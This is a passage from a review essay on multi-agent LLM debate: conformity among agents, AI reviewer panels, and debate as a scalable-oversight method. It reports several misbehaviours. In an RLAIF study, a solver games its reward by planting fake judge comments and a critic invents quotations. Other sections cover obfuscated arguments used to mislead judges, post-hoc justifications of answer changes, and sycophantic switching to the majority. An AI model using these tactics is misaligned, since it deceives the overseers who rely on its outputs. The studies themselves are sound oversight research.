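Batra and colleagues tested this view by having three copies of one model answer each question and then revise their answers for three rounds, either in debate or, in the reflection control, alone. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral and political issues, and whether to comply with risky requests, and 1,700 of these have a reference answer.

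They allowed up to 2,048 tokens per reply. Under the 512-token limit that Choi and colleagues used, 28% to 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's replies ran out of space before reaching an answer. This makes it more likely that short limits distorted some earlier comparisons of debate and voting.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (within chance) | +1.2 points |
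| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Batra and colleagues say the vote and the debate use matched amounts of computation, but the vote counts only the three first answers, while the debate takes 12 generations. A vote among 12 samples might have erased a one-point lead for debate. The reflection control used as many generations as the debate, and the differences in accuracy between the two were inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. Llama was clearly more accurate with debate than with reflection, but mainly because its accuracy fell when it revised alone.

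Unanimous wrong answers became more common with all three models. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. These figures exclude questions with numeric answers, and therefore much of the mathematics, where debate has had some of its best results. They include moral and safety questions, on which a "wrong" answer may only differ from the judgment built into the benchmark.

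Longer debates produced even more agreement. On questions that had initially divided the agents, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after 12 rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after 12 rounds of reflection. By then, the number of effective independent voters, n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ), was between 1.02 and 1.07 with debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 with reflection. These values correspond to a correlation ρ of at least 0.9 with debate and between about 0.2 and 0.4 with reflection.

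Adding agents can't make up for this. For N agents the formula becomes n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, a hundred agents are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

A fall in n would be harmless if it came from agents with correct answers persuading agents with wrong ones, but then accuracy would have risen by much more than a point.

*PACE* found a larger effect with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Debate was only about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, so it produced roughly as many errors, but far more of them were unanimous. A developer who sent only split decisions to a human reviewer would let through almost seven times as many wrong answers after debate. Part of the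 increase may come from revision itself, because the independent samples got no second attempt, as agents in a reflection control would.

### What makes an agent change its answer

To find out at what point agents change their answers, Batra and colleagues reran the replies in which an agent had done so, giving it the same message but requiring an answer before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen, this forced answer matched the new answer it had originally given in 65.4% of the changes made in debate and 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

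In debate, then, much of the reasoning that an agent writes after changing its answer comes too late to have caused the change. An agent's statement that it rechecked its work and found a mistake is weak evidence that it did so.

The agents weren't necessarily copying, since they had read their peers' arguments before the interruption and a model can take in an argument while reading it. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues showed agents either only their peers' final answers or only their reasoning, and measured the change in the ratio of the probability of the peer's answer to that of the agent's own. With Qwen, the answers alone multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. Agents therefore do more than count answers, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale theorem. But the experiment doesn't show that sound reasoning influenced them more than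 unsound reasoning.

A description of the peer also mattered. Batra and colleagues introduced it as a tenured professor in the field or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. These are the average effects on the same ratio:

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor record to a strong one | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
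| From member of the public to professor | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | × 0.8 | × 0.4 | × 0.4 |

Track record outweighed status in every model, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. That ordering is sensible, but the records were invented and the agents could not check them, so a false record would give a wrong answer the same extra weight. If the hospital's developer wants the statistician to have more influence on questions about test accuracy, a title may do little, and a line about past performance will help only if someone has measured that performance.

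Agents also favoured their own answers. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's reply as the agent's own previous answer, without changing its text, the ratio shifted toward that reply by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the reply elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. This fits the earlier finding in *Silent Dissent* that a model conforms to its peers much more often when it can't see its own previous answer. Favouring one's own answer is no better a guide to the truth than following the majority, but it slows the loss of independence.

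### When a round of debate lowers accuracy

Even agents that correct mistakes more readily than they make new ones can become less accurate in debate. *PACE* restates the condition under which a round helps as a threshold. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability a (earlier called r) and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b (earlier h), gains and losses cancel out when the share of right agents is

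p* = a / (a + b).

Debate raises a group's accuracy if it starts below p* and lowers it if it starts above. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, p* is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 points and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 points, rising to 66%. A group that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 9, falling to 84%.

Each further round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − a − b, here 0.6. The first group rises to 69.6% and the second falls to 80.4%, and both approach 75%. More rounds therefore bring a strong group closer to the level of a weak one.

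The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers are right. This doesn't hold for agents that follow the majority, since a lone right agent is much more likely to switch to a wrong answer than one of four right agents. For such agents, p* is at best a rough average over easy and hard questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured both rates. They ran teams of ten copies of one model, which answered and then revised twice. GSM-Hard is a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and their "MMLU-Hard" covers five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Their self-correction condition is a reflection control. The thresholds below follow from the measured rates:

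| Model and test | a | b | p* | Single answer | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
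| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

In all six cases, accuracy rose if the single answer's accuracy was below the threshold and fell if it was above. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result because the rates come from the same debates, so it illustrates the formula more than it tests it.

The threshold also can't show whether the exchange of answers caused a change. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 25.6% to 58.8% after debate, but self-correction reached 61.0%. Self-correction beat debate in every comparison, though the differences for Llama could have been due to chance. It also used between a third and a half as many tokens. When agents instead read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, Qwen scored 63.2% in mathematics, significantly higher than in the real debate.

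Bertalanič and Fortuna notice that Qwen agents corrected errors at a higher rate than they made them, yet did worse as a team than under self-correction. They conclude that the vote must be discarding the gains. That explanation isn't necessary, because the individual agents had barely improved and there was little for the vote to discard. On MMLU-Hard, 43% of Qwen's single answers were wrong and 57% were right, so the rates imply a gain of about 8 points and a loss of about 7 per round.

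Agreement usually rose, as the view predicts. With Llama in mathematics, the average share of agents giving the most common answer was 67.6% after debate and 46.5% after self-correction. Ministral was the exception. In mathematics, its agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers, but agreement fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Group pressure doesn't explain this confusion, because it would have raised agreement.

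Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, which they call "modal sycophancy". The measure counts these changes as sycophancy even when they correct an error. Qwen's replies in mathematics averaged only about 80 tokens, and agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of fully argued criticism.

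### Majority pressure

If agents yield to the majority, an agent with the right answer should be most likely to switch when no other agent agrees with it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found this pattern on all three benchmarks they used. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed. They then compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. After debate, accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K, and rose in the rest.

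Most of the large losses involved weak models. A group of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, while the score for three copies of GPT-4o mini changed by no more than 0.8 points on any benchmark. After debate, three copies of Mistral scored 24.4% on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four options. Some of that loss may come from agents that failed to state an answer in the required form.

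Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers and should maximise it. The agents still abandoned right answers at about the same rate, and in many cases more often. This instruction should have helped if the agents could identify the right answer but gave it up to agree with the others. Its failure suggests that they often couldn't identify it.

The experiments had no reflection control, so some of the losses may have come from asking the models again. One of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, is the one that lost accuracy in tests by Batra and colleagues when it revised its answers alone.

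In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles, in which agents can check every step. The agents read statements from several characters and work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, which are knaves, who always lie, and which are spies, who may do either. Three agents, usually different models, first proposed a full solution, then discussed one character at a time and revised their view of that character before moving on.

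Agents that began in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority recovered much less often, in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure. But these agents held the wrong answer before the discussion started, so they may instead have been slow to give up their own view. Agents in a minority also kept right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, which fits the second explanation.

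The same study has some of the most impressive results in favour of debate. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, from 6.0% to 46.7% with six, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The individual agents also improved greatly. Reversals of an initially wrong majority contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

Conformity can't produce gains like these, since a group that only follows its first majority ends with the answer it started with. The gains are also consistent with the threshold, because groups that start this low have much to gain and little to lose. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the exchange, because the agents returned to the puzzle once for every character, no control had them do so alone, and a stronger model, GPT-5, could break ties at the end. Even so, the results give good reason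 not to treat conformity as a fixed trait of language models, since stronger models often overturned a majority when working on claims they could check.

### Whether hostile instructions help

Telling agents to be more combative is an obvious remedy if they agree too easily. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested how much such instructions change. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. At each turn, an agent replied to another's argument, with instructions to seek common ground, be neutral, or stress-test the other position. It also reported how much it agreed with that argument and which option it now chose.

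Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly turns and in only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones, depending on the committee. An outside model that read the replies without seeing the agents' labels gave the same rating in more than four fifths of cases, so the replies changed along with the labels. But the agents rarely switched options, doing so in about one turn in twenty, and their final choice matched their initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

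A hostile instruction therefore produces a more hostile transcript, which a reader could easily mistake for a more thorough examination. Qian didn't measure answer quality, and on these questions changing position would be no better than keeping it. Qian also set the tone separately for each turn, so the figures for final choices don't compare entirely hostile debates with entirely friendly ones.

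Research on people supports a similar conclusion. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more and better solutions than one told to play devil's advocate. The comparison with language models is loose, since it is unclear what sincerity would mean for them. The nearest equivalent is probably an agent that reached a different answer before anyone told it to disagree.

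Committees of different models are more likely to contain such an agent, and they disagreed more in Qian's two-member debates. When instructed to be hostile, agents from different model families leaned toward disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model, which mostly continued to lean toward agreement.

This distinction may also explain two results from earlier sections that seem to conflict. Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped more when agents were told not to hold back their disagreement, while Hu and colleagues found that assigning debaters to opposite sides usually lowered accuracy. Telling agents not to hold back brings out doubts they already have, but assigning an agent a side makes it defend an answer whether or not it has any support.

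### Stubborn on opinions, compliant on facts

The agents in Qian's study appear to resist changing their answers, while those in most of the factual studies appear to conform. Part of the difference comes from which questions the researchers counted. Suppose three agents discuss 100 questions and agree from the start on 90 of them. On each of the other ten, the one dissenter joins the majority. Only 10 of the 300 answers change, so 96.7% stay the same, even though every disagreement ends in conformity. Qian's figures include questions on which the agents already agreed, while the 12-round figures from Batra and colleagues cover only questions that had divided them.

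Counting can't explain everything, however. Qian also read the probabilities that two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, assigned to the answer options. The probability of the option an agent already held stayed close to 1 even after another agent had argued against that option. Qwen's rating of its own earlier statement did slip from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" after an objection in 46 of 55 cases, but its choice stayed the same.

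The kind of question probably matters too. A peer's solution to a mathematics problem can expose a definite mistake, or seem to, while an argument for term limits rarely refutes the opposing view. Batra and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on both knowledge and values questions. Peers' messages had a larger effect on the knowledge questions, but they still multiplied the ratio between the peer's answer and the agent's own by about seven on the values questions.

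The remaining difference may come from the models. Qian's committees used GPT-5.6 models and others larger than the three that Batra and colleagues tested. The committee members also responded to one peer at a time instead of a whole group. No experiment described here varies the kind of question, the size of the model and the form of debate separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the difference.

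### Panels of AI reviewers

Most of the evidence for conformity comes from copies of small models. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, studied panels of up to eight stronger models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. The panels reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The researchers compared the panels' judgments with the recorded human judgments at four stages: independent review, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among reviewers, and the area chair's final decision.

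Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, and their eight reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models had not yet discussed the papers, so debate can't have caused the problem. Models from different developers apparently share many of the same blind spots.

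The reviewers agreed more as discussion went on, but their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), a news report on the study, says that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings converged without moving closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

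In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison favors the human reviews, because they had helped produce the conference's decisions. Still, an editor who treated unanimous verdicts as nearly conclusive would have departed from the conference about twice as often with AI reviews.

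All of this assumes that human ratings are the right standard, and they may not be. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, so a panel that departs from the human reviewers might be right. But a better review doesn't guarantee a more accurate score, and it is hard to explain the convergence by supposing that the panel is right. If human scores are noisy but roughly centred on a paper's true quality, models that correct one another should on average move closer to those scores, unless the human reviewers share a bias that the models are correcting. Nothing in the study suggests such a bias.

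### Telling correction from conformity

Supporters of debate can fairly reply that agents who correct one another also converge. More agreement, fewer effective voters and frequent switching to the majority can all occur in a successful debate. Unanimous wrong answers can become more common even when debate helps, because if a group always ends in agreement, all its remaining errors are unanimous.

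A better test is to look at who wins when the agents are split. Suppose three agents divide two to one on 200 yes-or-no questions. The majority is right on 100 of them, and the lone dissenter is right on the other 100. If every debate ends unanimous, these are two possible outcomes:

| | Conformity | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lone right agent persuades the others | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Lone wrong agent persuades the others | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
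| Right answers before debate | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Right answers after debate | 100 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

Agreement is complete in both columns, but in the second a dissenter is much more likely to prevail when it is right. The important comparison is between the rates a and b in debate and the same rates in reflection, measured separately for majority and minority agents. By that standard, the logic puzzles show signs of real correction, though a control is still needed, while the controlled experiments on small models show a small gain at best.

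This test needs an answer key, which the hospital in the running example doesn't have, and the agents' agreement can't replace one. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference at which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers err independently, their nominations are equally compatible with human experts accepting all 200, none of them, or any number in between.

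The experts then read the 200 nominated papers and accept 120, which shows how many of the nominations were good but not how many good papers the reviewers missed. The overlap between reviewers helps estimate that number. Of the accepted papers that the third reviewer passed over, 30 were nominated only by the first reviewer, 30 only by the second, and 6 by both. If those two reviewers choose independently, they and the third missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. If they tend to like the same papers, as AI reviewers do, 150 is a minimum, because their larger overlap makes the estimate too low. Having experts read a random 192 of the 800 papers the reviewers rejected should therefore turn up at least 36 good ones.

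The hospital could do something similar by storing the agents' first answers and having its own staff check a random sample of the panel's conclusions. The sample should include unanimous conclusions, because many of the errors after a debate will be among them.

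## The view that debate serves a judge, not the debaters

The loss of independence among debating agents matters less if nobody relies on their agreement. In debate for a judge, which comes from AI safety research, the arguments only have to help the judge see what to check, whether or not the debaters change their answers.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, each agent tries only to win. True answers have the advantage if, as they put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They offered the game mainly as a training method. An agent that loses whenever its opponent exposes a falsehood should learn to give true answers, and after training it could answer questions without a debate.

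One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all 64. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob disputes a false one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way.

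| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 49 |

After six splits, the judge only has to decide whether 49 is prime. It is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. For numbers up to a million, about 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had claimed 18 and counted correctly throughout, Bob could not have won by disputing any range.

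Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far this can go. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. By itself, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an agent may supply one statement x for H to check, H can also settle questions in NP, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. With a reply y from an opponent, the answer is yes if

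∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if Alice can make a statement to which Bob has no successful reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, optimal debate can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. They include who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs on the final step. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. In their only experiment, which was much simpler, two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that could see nothing else. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

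### Evidence the judge cannot see

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge did not. One debater defended the right answer to a hard question about the story, and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Each turn could contain up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story, so the judge could trust them without trusting the debater.

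The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison is a little uneven because the consultancies began months after the debates.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from an expert obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilled expert would be better at obscuring it. With GPT-4 in the expert roles, debate was no better than consultancy.

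In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of skill by making models more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The models already argued well for right answers, so extra persuasiveness mostly helped consultants with wrong ones. With stronger judges, accuracy under debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge who could read the text.

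*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, and added a baseline in which the judge answered alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. It clearly beat the judge's own answer only on tasks where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

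That is an important limit on the early successes. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge may do better with no adviser than with one who is wrong half the time. And when a judge starts with no evidence, two opponents choosing quotations will usually supply some. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence, and less of it from exposing bad reasoning.

### Answers the judge can check directly

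*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hidden evidence. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, a second copy of that model also assessed the answer and was free to agree with it, so neither copy had to defend a claim it considered false.

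The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
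| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (within chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (within chance) |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points, but the gain was still much larger than chance would explain.

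Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The team's later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

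Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique supplied most of the benefit, so these results support criticism more than extended debate.

Very weak judges may get more help from a consensus than from a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreements step by step and present a consensus to the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The result comes from one pair of advisers. The method is also risky, because a judge that can't follow an argument can't tell whether the advisers agreed because one found a mistake or because one gave in.

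### People judging disputed facts

Human judges often bring their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy for people with differing beliefs about COVID-19, using 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar experiment with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics.

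Each question offered one true and one false statement. One question asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Every participant judged a single session, choosing a statement before reading the session and again afterward. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

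Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. These are some of the results, with the models given no artificial beliefs:

| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is statistically significant, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random second answers would have raised their score by almost nine points. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a gap of that size between such small groups could easily be chance.

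Still, participants improved without a hidden text to draw on. The debaters knew facts that most participants didn't, so this did not test debate with an equally informed judge. The participants also had no verified quotations, which may be one reason more than 40% were still wrong afterwards.

Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often. Across the groups that read debates, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. These confident judgments were 28% of the total. An organisation could use such ratings to decide which verdicts to check first, though a quarter of the most confident ones were wrong.

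The model judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to gain from debate, and a skilled advocate for the wrong answer would mainly lead them into error. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be chance, and Gemma became no better than a coin toss.

### Training debaters to win

The experiments so far mostly used models not trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a form of training. In self-play, a model argues against copies of itself and learns from which side wins. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that self-play training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points without using the true answers. Training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.

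Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a much more demanding test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They started with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model is rewarded when another model, the judge, approves its answers. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the task.

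In one experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

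Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's evaluations also became less careful, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers. After the peak, accuracy held up in the debate version but fell in the baseline. This difference matters more than the two-point gain, because on a task with no answer key, a developer would not know when the peak had passed.

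However, the critic wasn't honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for votes against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. Without a length limit, it wrote long critiques that won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer to keep the game balanced. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

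With an even weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and wrote under 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the standard judge. The reply did not help with the standard judge itself. Replies therefore seem most useful when the critic is trained to win and the judge is easy to fool. This may be why Elasky and colleagues, whose critics were not trained to win, found that rebuttals didn't matter.

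### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the counting example, Bob had to know which half of each range Alice had miscounted. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", which a debater can know are wrong without being able to find the error.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks some number X, and splits the claim into two parts, that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one part is false, but an opponent who could tell which would be on the way to factoring the number. If the debate keeps splitting the range, it will almost always end in a small interval that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

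Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They were more worried by debates among people about physics problems, where they could build a similar argument for every question they studied. The dishonest debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After ten steps, the debater will have about five false premises to build on, and the opponent may not know which ones are false.

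A flawed argument can look the same as an honest one to a judge who checks only part of it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the flaw 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the judge will see only correct steps, as with a sound argument.

One response is to have the debater write out the entire argument so that the judge can check any part. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can then win with limited computation. But writing everything out gives up much of the advantage of narrowing a dispute without having to do so.

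A later proposal, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), keeps the narrowing but changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true. It doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
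4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats. The prover earns more the larger the errors it correctly identifies.
5. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, which will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

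An honest prover can win under two further assumptions, that it can answer every subclaim that might come up and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. By contrast, ρ is 100 for a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, because the chain could be certain to contain an error even if each step had only a 1% chance of being wrong.

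The protocol rejects any answer that has no stable argument, even if the answer is true. That is a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but it excludes many long proofs and calculations. The estimator's workload also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so each step can have only a few. The guarantee holds only if training finds the equilibrium of the game and the human is right about the final claim. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

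Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the protocol with small models, starting with Llama 3.2 1B, on questions about long texts. They report that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that the models' size isn't the only cause. But models this small may be unable to construct or assess such arguments, and in some debates the estimator didn't produce a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how capable models would behave.

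### What carries over to fusion

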